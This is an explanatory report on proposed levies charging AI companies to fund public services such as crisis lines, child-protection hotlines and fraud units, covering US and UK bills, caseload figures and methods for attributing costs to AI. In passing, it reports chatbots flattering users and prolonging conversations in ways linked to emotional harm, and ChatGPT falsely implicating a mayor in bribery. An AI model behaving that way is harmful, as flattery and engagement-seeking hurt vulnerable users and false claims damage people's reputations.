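# Industry levies to pay for public services that deal with AI-related harms

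## What a harm levy is, and what has been proposed for AI

A harm levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, and the money raised may go only to services that prevent, treat or repair harm linked to the industry's products. Governments have imposed such levies on gambling companies, tobacco companies and makers of hazardous chemicals. Since 2024, legislators, academics and some executives have proposed charges on the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), but most of these charges would serve other purposes.

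If some users of a new chatbot get worse as they talk to it and call a public crisis line for people thinking of suicide, the line needs more staff. A police fraud unit also needs more staff when criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice and more victims come forward. The company that sold the product does not have to pay for the extra staff in either case. Taxpayers pay, or nobody does and callers wait longer.

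An externality, in economics, is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of the subject from Carnegie Mellon University, traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who gave industrial smoke as an example in 1920. Pigou's remedy was a corrective tax equal to the harm from one more unit of the activity, so that whoever decides on the activity takes that harm into account.

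Suppose, using invented figures, that every million conversations with a chatbot lead to 20 extra calls to the crisis line, and that each call costs £40 to answer. The externality is £800 per million conversations, and a corrective tax would charge the company that amount. If the company redesigned the chatbot and halved the calls, its tax would drop to £400 per million conversations. A government that only wanted its money back could instead use cost recovery, which means setting a levy to raise what the funded services are expected to cost. At 10 billion conversations a year, the extra calls cost £8 million, and a charge of 0.4% on £2 billion of revenue would raise the same sum. The levy would pay for the staff just as well as the tax, but a company that halved its calls would still owe 0.4% of its revenue until somebody recalculated the rate. In an industry with many firms, it would then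 share the saving with its rivals.

Neither calculation determines where the money goes. That requires earmarking (called hypothecation in Britain), a rule that the government may spend the money from a charge only on a named purpose. US fuel taxes, for example, go into the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. Faivre and Cen point out that unless the statute contains such a rule, the revenue can go to unrelated public spending.

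### How a levy differs from other charges

Journalists and politicians use "levy" for almost any charge on companies. For this report, the important differences between these charges are who pays, when they pay, and who receives the money.

| Charge | Who pays | When | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tax | Anyone with the income, profit or purchase in question | Regularly, whether or not anyone has suffered harm | The general budget |
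| Harm levy | Every firm in a defined industry, often above a size threshold | Regularly, without proof that the firm broke a rule or hurt a particular person | Services that deal with harm linked to the industry |
| Regulatory fee | Firms that a regulator licenses or supervises | On application, or each year | The regulator's own costs |
| Fine | A firm that has broken a rule | After a finding against it | Usually the general budget |
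| Damages | A firm that a court holds responsible for a loss | After a claim succeeds | The person who suffered the loss |
| Insurance premium | A firm that wants cover, or must have it by law | Before any loss | The insurer, which pays claims against its customers |

The crisis line gets little from fines, damages or liability insurance. A firm can comply with every rule while its chatbot drives up the number of calls, so there may be nobody to fine. Damages go to a claimant who can trace a loss to a defendant, and a line that takes 5% more calls than last year would struggle to show which chatbot, if any, led to which call. Liability insurance pays out only when the insured firm owes damages, so it requires the same proof. A levy requires less. The government has to show that the industry as a whole adds to the service's work, and then divides the bill among the firms by some formula. The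 main unfairness of a levy is that careful firms pay alongside careless ones. Some advocates would combine a levy with liability in an AI version of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up polluted land.

### Three uses of industry money

Politicians who want AI companies to pay mean at least three different things by it, and the proposals are hard to understand until one separates them.

Some want the AI industry to fund its regulator. US tobacco companies already pay user fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of tobacco, and New York's assessment on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) is a similar levy. The sums are small by the industry's standards. Faivre and Cen cite a 2027 budget request of $73 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses the federal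 centre for testing AI models.

A charge can also pay for services that deal with the harm itself, and only a charge used this way is a harm levy. Britain's gambling levy, which replaced voluntary donations by operators, is one example. Another is part of the tobacco tax that California voters raised in 2016 through Proposition 56. Some of that money pays for teaching schoolchildren about tobacco.

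The remaining idea is to share AI's wealth, on the model of a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that pays for public spending or sends money directly to citizens. Alaska's fund, built on oil revenue, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The argument for these yearly payments is that the public owns part of the resource. That argument would hold even if oil harmed no one, and the size of the payments isn't based on the damage oil does.

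Regulators' fees, harm levies and wealth funds need to raise quite different amounts and have different tests of success. A regulator's fee works if the regulator can do its job, while a harm levy works if people who need help get it and the industry has covered the cost. A wealth fund can meet its own goals even when services such as crisis lines are short of staff.

### Faivre and Cen's case for taxing AI

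Faivre and Cen divide the purposes of an AI tax slightly differently: correcting harmful activity, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for oversight. They describe three ways a developer may respond to a corrective tax, such as one on the electricity that AI uses. It may cut the taxed activity, for instance by making its models give shorter answers. It may switch to methods that need less computing. Or it may raise its prices, so that customers pay, though higher prices also reduce demand and so can still serve the tax's purpose. None of these responses would do much for the crisis line, since a short answer to a desperate person can be as bad as a long one. A tax corrects only harm that rises and falls with its levy base, the quantity on which the government calculates the charge.

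A harm levy fits best under redistribution. Faivre and Cen argue that the people who cause AI's social costs are generally not the people who bear them, and that revenue can go to those who do. Most of their examples concern artists, displaced workers and households near data centres whose electricity bills rise. One example is close to the crisis-line case. They suggest that a tax on data centres' water or energy could pay for a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots.

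They also set out eight reasons for an AI tax and eight against, here paired by subject.

| Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Puts a price on harmful activity and pushes firms towards alternatives | Firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on |
| Money | Raises revenue for oversight and enforcement | Higher costs may slow innovation and productivity growth |
| Who bears the cost | Can support the workers and communities that AI burdens | Poor design can open loopholes and put the burden on the wrong people |
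| Administration | Uses tax offices, audits and procedures that already exist | Firms may restructure to avoid tax instead of reducing harm |
| Design | Governments can adjust the base, rate, taxpayer and exemptions | Lobbying can weaken the design |
| Definitions | Can shape incentives without a contested technical definition of AI | AI is hard to define, to measure and to link to particular harms |
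| Fit with other policy | Can work alongside other tools while those mature | Stand-in measures misprice harms that vary from place to place |
| Wider economy | Can replace revenue as taxes on labour shrink | Firms may move to places with lower taxes |

A wealth fund needs only a definition of an AI company, while a harm levy also needs evidence linking those companies to the service's extra work. Faivre and Cen list misinformation, discrimination and privacy loss among the harms that are hardest to attribute or value, and they think rights-based harms such as discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation. An advantage specific to the United States is that Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need a larger majority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

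### The proposals, sorted by use

The earliest of the main proposals was for a levy to fund regulators. In 2024 the British government announced £10 million to build up regulators' capacity to deal with AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee calculated that an equal split among 14 regulators would give each about £714,000, or roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. *AI Governance*, by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the committee's advice that the next government consider "a one-off or recurring industry levy" to supplement or replace Treasury funding of the regulators' AI work. The committee did not specify a rate or who would pay, and the levy would have funded supervision rather than services such as crisis lines.

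Two parliamentary reports on AI risks, published in autumn 2026, do not include a levy among their main proposals. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee's outline of its recommendations, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), covers bans on some uses, prior approval for others and duties along the supply chain, but does not cover who would pay for the regulator. The summary of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms", and five approaches to the risks, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Neither list includes a levy. In August the committee's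 chair, Liam Byrne, had argued in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) for a National AI Dividend Fund, a proposal to share the industry's wealth with the public.

American proposals are mostly about jobs, partly because the federal government relies heavily on payroll taxes. The Congressional Budget Office expects these to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI replaced workers on a large scale, the government would lose revenue just as more people claimed benefits.

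In an early proposal in 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called for an AI Horizon Fund, "fueled by contributions from leading AI companies", to retrain workers and raise unemployment payments, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* reported. Kelly did not say at first whether the contributions would be compulsory, and in May 2026 said only that a tax was possible. On 24 September 2026, Kelly introduced a bill. The largest technology companies would pay new taxes on AI and digital advertising to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026).

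Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs have a bill, public by early August 2026, that would tax major AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that each company would owe either 2% of the value of the tokens it handles or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with its affiliates, whichever is larger. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads or writes. A company with tokens worth $10 billion and $8 billion of such revenue, for instance, would owe $240 million, because the tax on its tokens would come to only $200 million. Those rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or below, and they climb as it rises. The proceeds would create jobs in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

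These two bills come close to being harm levies if losing a job to AI counts as harm, because the industry pays and the money has a named purpose connected with the product. Faivre and Cen hold that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but that its wider effects on public budgets and on the demand for people's skills may be. Neither bill, as reported, would pay for a crisis line, a fraud unit or any other service for people whom an AI product has hurt as users or as targets. The same is true of two looser Senate proposals. Ron Wyden has suggested a new excise tax, with part of the revenue for displaced workers, and Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, with the proceeds invested in workers.

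Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is a wealth-sharing measure on a much larger scale. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reported its introduction in June. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of all its equity. A firm with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who owned 10% of it would end up with 5%. A company that later issued more shares would owe the government a matching number, although news reports call the measure a one-time tax. The bill applies to companies with over $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. AI services count if they use a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations,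 a threshold that the Treasury would revise each year.

Congress could then spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value a year, less running costs. It could use the money for direct payments to Americans and for a decent standard of living, "including health care, education, housing, and a healthy and habitable environment". That wording is broad enough to cover a crisis line but reserves no money for one. Shares are also poorly suited to paying monthly salaries. Under the text, no payout may require selling them, so the obvious source of cash is dividends and other income.

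Proposals have also come from outside Congress. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process and putting the money in a sovereign wealth fund. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the way to make the public a co-owner of AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue published in October by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, covers taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation at every level of American government.

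Very little of this is law. Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The proposals by Kelly, Casar and Sanders are still bills. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a levy on AI firms to pay for services that deal with harm from their products, though a small or local scheme could have gone unnoticed.

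### Voluntary payments

Companies could instead contribute voluntarily. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, told Roll Call that partnerships with government should be voluntary and that companies already invest heavily in retraining workers. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted that this would be enough, because "it's hard for a firm to justify spending, investing in skills". A trained worker can leave for a competitor. A firm would find it even harder to justify funding a crisis line, which doesn't provide it with skilled staff and may also serve people who used a competitor's chatbot.

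A donor also chooses how much to give, to whom, and when to stop. That may be tolerable for a research grant, but a helpline with counsellors on permanent contracts needs to know next year's income. Its managers may also hesitate to publish awkward figures about the company that funds it.

Several executives have gone beyond donations and spoken in favour of compulsory schemes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from the use of models, while acknowledging that it was against his own financial interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said that his firm would pay a 10% tax on its use of tokens. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. A company might prefer a tax to a donation because its competitors would have to pay the tax too. But when Osmonbekov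 asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they backed the taxes now before Congress, neither answered.

### Should the industry pay, or everyone?

The main argument for a levy is that those who profit from a product should meet the costs it imposes on other people. If taxpayers fund the extra counsellors, people who have never used a chatbot subsidise the companies that sell them, and the product looks cheaper than it is. Ramzanali also objects that tax preferences already help to finance the AI boom, which contributes little to public funds in return. On the practical side, Faivre and Cen note in discussing oversight that a charge on the sector can raise money every year without depending on the changing priorities of annual budgets.

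Opponents say governments already have the taxes they need. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI does not make it impossible to tax income and consumption. He also doubts that anyone can say what counts as one token or one robot, which would make either hard to tax. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation argued that any special excise on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness, and that companies would pass it on to consumers, with the poorest bearing the heaviest burden. Bray would rather extend value-added tax, a sales tax that about 170 countries collect at each stage of production, to digital services that now escape it. When Roll Call asked an unnamed industry lobbyist about Kelly's plan to tax companies for social disruption, the lobbyist replied, "how do you quantify and put a tax on that?"

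General taxation has two other advantages. It can take more from people with higher incomes, whereas a levy that companies pass on charges everyone the same amount per subscription, whatever they earn. It also lets the government move money when needs change. If calls to the crisis line fell and AI-assisted fraud doubled, a finance ministry could shift funds within a year, while changing a narrow earmark might require new legislation.

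Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, disputes that the existing tax system is adequate, since in his view the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies. This supports taxing AI companies more heavily, but it does not show that the money should be reserved for harm services. His disagreement with Holtz-Eakin is largely about revenue and jobs, and it applies only in part to harm levies. Holtz-Eakin's argument is strongest against charges meant to raise general revenue, because other taxes can do that. A harm levy depends on a narrower claim, that a public service has a measurable extra cost and that a particular industry caused it. If a government can establish this, paying the cost out of income tax means charging people who did not cause it. Without that evidence, the levy is an ordinary tax on one sector, and Bray's objections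 apply in full.

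## Which public services bear the cost, and how much of it is due to AI

Published caseload figures don't show how much of a service's work is due to AI, because they combine harm that AI caused with increases that have little to do with it. A chatbot might deepen a user's depression and lead to a crisis line call that would not have happened otherwise. But a fraudster who clones a voice for a scam might have tried the same scam in his own voice, and the police would have had the case anyway. Reports can also rise because a new law makes companies pass on what they used to ignore, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

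### Crisis lines and mental health care

Use of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a free 24-hour American service that people can call, text or message online, has grown quickly. *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, an August 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the service received 23% more contacts in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier.

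That growth can't be attributed to chatbots, because it could come from a larger share of people in crisis using the line. The line opened only in July 2022, and fewer than one in five people in crisis use it (Wise, 2026, *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*). If 100 people are in crisis and the number who call rises from 15 to 18, the line gets 20% more calls although nobody new is in distress. GAO also found that the rises and falls in 2025 were similar to those in earlier years.

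More calls to the 988 crisis line may be good news. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study that found 4,400 fewer suicides than projected among people aged 15 to 34 after the line opened. That was a fall of 11%, and the fall was 18% in the states that used 988 most. The study does not prove that the line prevented those deaths, but it is a reason not to treat every call as damage. Chatbots also send people to the line. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide instructions and to show local crisis resources instead, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A levy charged per call would penalise the company for showing those resources.

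The most quoted figures about chatbot users in crisis come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that each week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the percentages into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week worldwide.

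Those people were in distress while using ChatGPT, and some of them would have been in distress without it. OpenAI says that every society has mental illness, so a product with this many users will always have some in crisis. It also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, which can make up a large share of the count when the events are this rare. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and OpenAI made no correction, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. A harm estimate would need a comparison with similar people who do not use chatbots, which OpenAI did not publish alongside the percentages.

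The evidence that chatbots have harmed particular people is stronger. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, and that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. The report finds growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional harm, but little evidence that it causes such harm across a whole population. Fifty cases are enough to worry a regulator, but a crisis line can't use them to estimate what share of its calls is due to AI.

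### Child-protection hotlines

Hotlines that handle child sexual abuse material have a more direct claim to levy funding, because staff can often see that a picture is AI-generated. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from technology companies and the public and received 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

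Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing investigators could act on. NCMEC sorts most of the others by what happened.

| AI-linked reports in 2025, without Amazon's | Number | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse material in AI training data | Over 12,000 | Companies found material in data they had collected |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | Over 7,000 | Material that would not exist without AI |
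| Users uploading a file and prompting a model to generate material | Over 30,000 | Attempts, not all of which need have succeeded |
| Users altering abuse files with AI, without text prompts | Over 145,000 | Offenders used AI on material that already existed |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | Over 3,000 | Offenders used AI in the exploitation |
| Role of AI unclear | Over 133,000 | A link to AI and little else |

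These categories add up to about 330,000. Another version of NCMEC's page puts the unclear reports at more than 200,000, which would bring the total close to 400,000. Depending on the definition, AI's share of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025 was 7% (all reports linked to AI), about 2% (excluding Amazon's) or 0.03% (only reports about users who generated or possessed AI-made material). NCMEC's figures could therefore be used to argue for or against a large levy.

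The number of reports is also a poor measure of the work involved. A million reports with no usable information may take less time than one case in which a classmate has made fake nude images of a child. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone with direct access to the child. Its staff also label AI-generated files that companies have not flagged. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the reporting companies flagged just over 11,000. Staff hours spent on AI-linked cases would be a much better basis for charging the industry.

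A change in the law can multiply reports too. The REPORT Act, a 2024 federal law, widened online platforms' duty to report child sex trafficking. Platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the Act and considers the new figure closer to the true number of children trafficked online, which means that much of the harm existed before anybody reported it. The extra reports still need staff, so a levy might reasonably pay for handling them even though the harm is not new.

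In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, finds and removes child sexual abuse material. Whether its figures for AI-generated material rose or fell in 2025 depends on what is counted. Reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of AI-generated images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

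They have since gone up again. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). In those six months, children also sent more reports of faked or manipulated images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that blocks such pictures, than in all of 2025. Those reports are better evidence of new harm than the image counts, because each comes from a child who needs help. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look, and its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns against reading its findings as a measure of global prevalence. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material in 2025, of which 491, or about 0.16%, contained AI-generated material.

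These hotlines have the clearest evidence of any service that AI creates work for them. On current figures, AI-related cases are still a small part of their caseload, but they are growing fast and are unusually distressing.

### Fraud, cyber-attacks, courts and lost jobs

Fraud victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, so police records will miss some AI-assisted fraud. The records can also overstate AI's effect, because criminals would have committed some of the same frauds without it. If police identify 10,000 frauds that used AI, and older methods would have succeeded in 7,000 of them, AI added 3,000 cases. Victim support services have the same problem counting the cases due to AI. A convincing imitation of a relative may also leave victims more shaken and in need of more help, which would raise the cost per case.

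Public teams that respond to cyber-attacks can usually establish how an attacker got in, but it is harder to tell whether an AI model helped to write the attack. Defenders use the same models to look for flaws, and every serious flaw they report creates urgent work for a public team, even if no attacker ever uses it. Some of the extra workload would then come from efforts to improve security.

AI makes it easy to write a claim to a court, ombudsman or other complaint body. If filings double because people who could never afford a lawyer now have help, the court needs more staff but nobody has suffered harm. A judge who spends a day checking invented precedents, however, is dealing with a harm caused by AI. A simple count of filings would not distinguish between these two kinds of extra work.

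Services for displaced workers know how many people claim benefits but not why each job disappeared. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or use it to avoid replacing people who leave, which creates no redundancy to record. The wider cost may not show up at job centres. Faivre and Cen cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a firm that automates its workers' jobs saves their wages, while other firms lose those workers as customers. No single employer has a reason to count that loss. This supports a corrective tax on automation more than a levy to fund retraining.

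### Calculating the share due to AI

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how many cases of an illness are due to something like smoking. The attributable fraction (AF) is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure:

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the rate of cases among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. An RR of 1 means the two rates are equal, and an RR of 1.25 means the rate is 25% higher among exposed people.

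In this invented example, a country has one million adults and a mental health service that costs £400 million a year. One adult in five uses chatbots heavily (p = 0.2), and heavy users are 25% more likely to need the service (RR = 1.25). If 1% of the 800,000 other adults need it, that is 8,000 cases. The rate among the 200,000 heavy users is then 1.25%, or 2,500 cases. At the 1% rate, heavy users would have had 2,000 cases, so 500 of the 10,500 total cases are extra. Those 500 are 4.8% of the total, and the same share of the service's budget is about £19 million. The formula gives the same percentage: (0.2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.048.

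A modest change in the relative risk changes the bill a great deal.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Cost to the £400 million service |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.0% | £4 million |
| 1.25 | 4.8% | £19 million |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | £36 million |

Small or moderately sized studies often cannot distinguish a relative risk of 1.05 from one of 1.5, but a relative risk of 1.5 costs the industry nine times as much. The calculation also assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of cases. If half of the £400 million is spent on buildings, software and other things whose cost 500 more patients would not change, the extra cost at a relative risk of 1.25 is closer to £9.5 million.

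### Why the method works better for smoking

Smokers get lung cancer at roughly 15 to 30 times the rate of people who have never smoked. When the relative risk is that high, the attributable fraction depends little on the exact risk. If 15% of people smoked, smoking would account for 68% of lung cancers at a relative risk of 15 and 81% at a relative risk of 30, so doubling the relative risk would raise the fraction by only a fifth. It is also implausible that smokers already had fifteen times the risk before they started smoking.

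People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or depressed, and this alone could easily produce a relative risk of 1.25. JCOTS found that documented cases of harm generally involved people who had gone to a chatbot for intimacy or mental health support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of non-users are depressed, that 15% of heavy users were depressed before they started using chatbots, and that each year 5% of depressed people and 0.5% of everyone else need the service. Heavy users would then need it 1.24 times as often as non-users even if chatbots had no effect. Under the formula, the industry would pay about £18 million for harm it had not caused.

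Researchers can reduce this error by following the same people over time, or by comparing places that got a product early with places that got it late. Randomised trials are better still where they are ethical, but they would need to be very large to detect a change in something as rare as suicide.

Most crises also have several causes. Somebody may call a crisis line after losing a job, drinking heavily and talking to a chatbot late into the night. If removing any one of the three would have prevented the call, each can reasonably be called a cause, and separate estimates for unemployment, alcohol and chatbots will count the call three times. The fractions for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. If levies on alcohol and AI companies both used this method, they could charge twice for the same call.

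The estimate also depends on what counts as exposure. For smoking, researchers can count cigarettes per day and years of smoking. For chatbots, surveys cited by JCOTS found that about 50% of American adults use them, 25% use them almost daily, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. With the relative risk held at 1.25, those three definitions would put the cost to the £400 million service at £44 million, £24 million and £14 million. The relative risk would differ too, since asking a chatbot for a recipe is different from seeking emotional support. A study has to use the same definition for the share of people exposed and the relative risk. Companies hold the records of who used what and for how long. According to JCOTS, outside researchers have to gather their own data slowly and often indirectly.

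The product also changes faster than researchers can study it. OpenAI estimated that a 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations. If that made users safer, a relative risk measured on the earlier version would have been too high within weeks of the update. By contrast, tobacco researchers could follow smokers for 20 years while the product stayed much the same.

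### Whether benefits should count against harm

Chatbots cause some people to use public services, but they may make others less likely to do so. For example, someone who cannot sleep may feel better after talking to a chatbot and not call anyone. In a survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional, which suggests that this sort of use is common. Governments therefore have to choose whether to charge for gross harm (all the cases that AI causes) or net harm (those cases minus the ones that it prevents).

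The attributable fraction, as usually measured, is a net figure. The 500 extra cases in the example could be 1,000 people whom chatbots made ill enough to need help, minus 500 whom chatbots kept well. The relative risk would still be 1.25 and the net cost £19 million. The gross cost would be £38 million, but a researcher could find it only by working out which users had done better and which worse. If chatbots prevented more cases than they caused, the relative risk would fall below 1 and the formula would give a negative bill.

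Those who favour netting argue that a levy is supposed to pay for extra work. The service in the example has 500 more patients, so money for 1,000 would pay for staff it does not need. Netting also rewards a company for making a product that helps people.

The objection to subtracting benefits from harms is that they fall on different people. The family of somebody who died gains nothing from a stranger's better night's sleep. Customers also already pay companies for the benefits, but the price leaves out the harm. And netting can lead to grotesque claims, such as a tobacco company taking credit for the pensions that governments never have to pay to smokers who die early.

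A net charge also faces a practical objection, because the harm and the benefit may come from separate features. JCOTS lists flattery, designs that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them among the features associated with emotional harm. If a company could remove those and keep the parts that help people sleep, a net charge would let the benefits offset harm that the company could have avoided.

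If a levy only recovers costs, it seems right to subtract only the savings that AI brings to the same service. A chatbot's value to programmers, for example, should not reduce what its company pays towards crisis care. Savings should be measured in money rather than number of cases, because chatbots may take over the easy calls and leave counsellors with the hard ones. If a crisis line lost 10,000 short calls costing £20 each and gained 2,000 long ones costing £150 each, it would have 8,000 fewer calls but need another £100,000. Companies that want credit for preventing cases should meet the same standard of proof as a government that wants to charge them for causing cases. The case for charging for all the harm, with no offset, is stronger for a corrective tax when the harmful feature can be priced separately.

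### Which harms suit a levy

A levy works best for harm that is frequent, spread thinly over many people, and costly to an existing public service. If the harm is frequent, the service can predict next year's workload. When it is spread thinly, few victims can prove which company was responsible, so lawsuits recover little. Officials can use an existing service's budget to estimate what the harm costs and later set the levy rate.

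| Service | Fit with a levy | What would show AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection hotlines | Good | Staff hours on AI-linked cases, with reports that contain no usable information costed separately |
| Crisis lines and mental health care | Good in principle, but the evidence is weak | Chatbot use among callers compared with similar people who did not call |
| Fraud policing and victim support | Fairly good | Close examination of a random sample of cases, with an estimate of how many would have happened anyway |
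| Public cyber-incident response | Mixed, since a few large attacks can dominate the cost | Reviews of past incidents, with flaws found by defenders kept apart |
| Courts and complaint bodies | Limited to waste such as invented precedents | Staff time on a sample of filings |
| Help for displaced workers | Better suited to a broader tax | Benefit claims in occupations more and less exposed to AI |

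A levy could pay for preparation for a rare AI-related disaster, such as a standing response team, but not for the disaster itself. If a disaster costing £500 billion had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be £500 million a year. A levy set at that level would raise £5 billion over ten years, or 1% of the cost of the disaster. Until the disaster happened, the money would sit unused, and ministers would be tempted to spend it on something else. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares AI with nuclear accidents, for which private insurers cover losses up to a limit and governments often cover losses above it. The paper also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that may not provide a clear public good.

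A levy is also unsuited to harm with one identifiable culprit, for which liability is the better tool. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He knew what the false statement was and which company's product had generated it. The claim did not go ahead, and it would have raised hard questions about which country's law applied, but a levy on all AI firms would not have restored his reputation.

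## Which firms pay, and on what measure

Several companies are involved in providing a chatbot, and a government could impose a levy on any of them to fund a crisis line. A companion app, for example, sells subscriptions to a chatbot that acts as a friend. The app company pays a model developer for the tokens its subscribers use, as do other businesses, such as an insurer that has automated its customer service. The developer trains and runs its language model on computing power rented from a data-centre operator, which installs processors made by a chip company.

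| Stage | What a government could charge | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip sales | The chip maker while chips are scarce, since buyers already pay as much as they are willing to; otherwise its customers |
| Data-centre operator | Electricity, water or rented computing time | Developers and other tenants, unless they can easily rent elsewhere |
| Model developer | Training compute, tokens, revenue or profit | The developer's investors, or its customers through higher token prices |
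| App company | Users, subscriptions or advertising revenue | Subscribers, or the app's owners if competitors hold prices down |
| Business user | Spending on AI | The business's customers, staff or owners |

The company that pays the levy may pass the cost on to someone else. Economists call the final distribution of the cost its incidence. Faivre and Cen explain that incidence depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices and on how the market works, but they do not estimate it for any AI product. Suppose every companion app costs £10 a month and owes a 2% levy. The apps can probably all raise their prices to about £10.20, so subscribers would bear the cost. If the levy exempts a small rival that still charges £10, a large app may have to absorb the 20p itself. A company with a free service has no price to raise, so it would accept lower profits, show more adverts or offer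 less.

The crisis line gets its money in each of these cases, but some are fairer than others. Collecting from model developers is easy because there are few of them. But a developer would probably raise its token prices for everyone, so the insurer would help pay for harm linked to companion apps. Faivre and Cen think a charge close to the customer is more natural when harm grows with use and customers have less harmful alternatives. They prefer to charge the developer when the mere availability of a powerful model causes the damage. Crisis calls probably grow with use, which favors charging the company that sells to the public. That company also decides whether its chatbot flatters people or tries to keep them talking.

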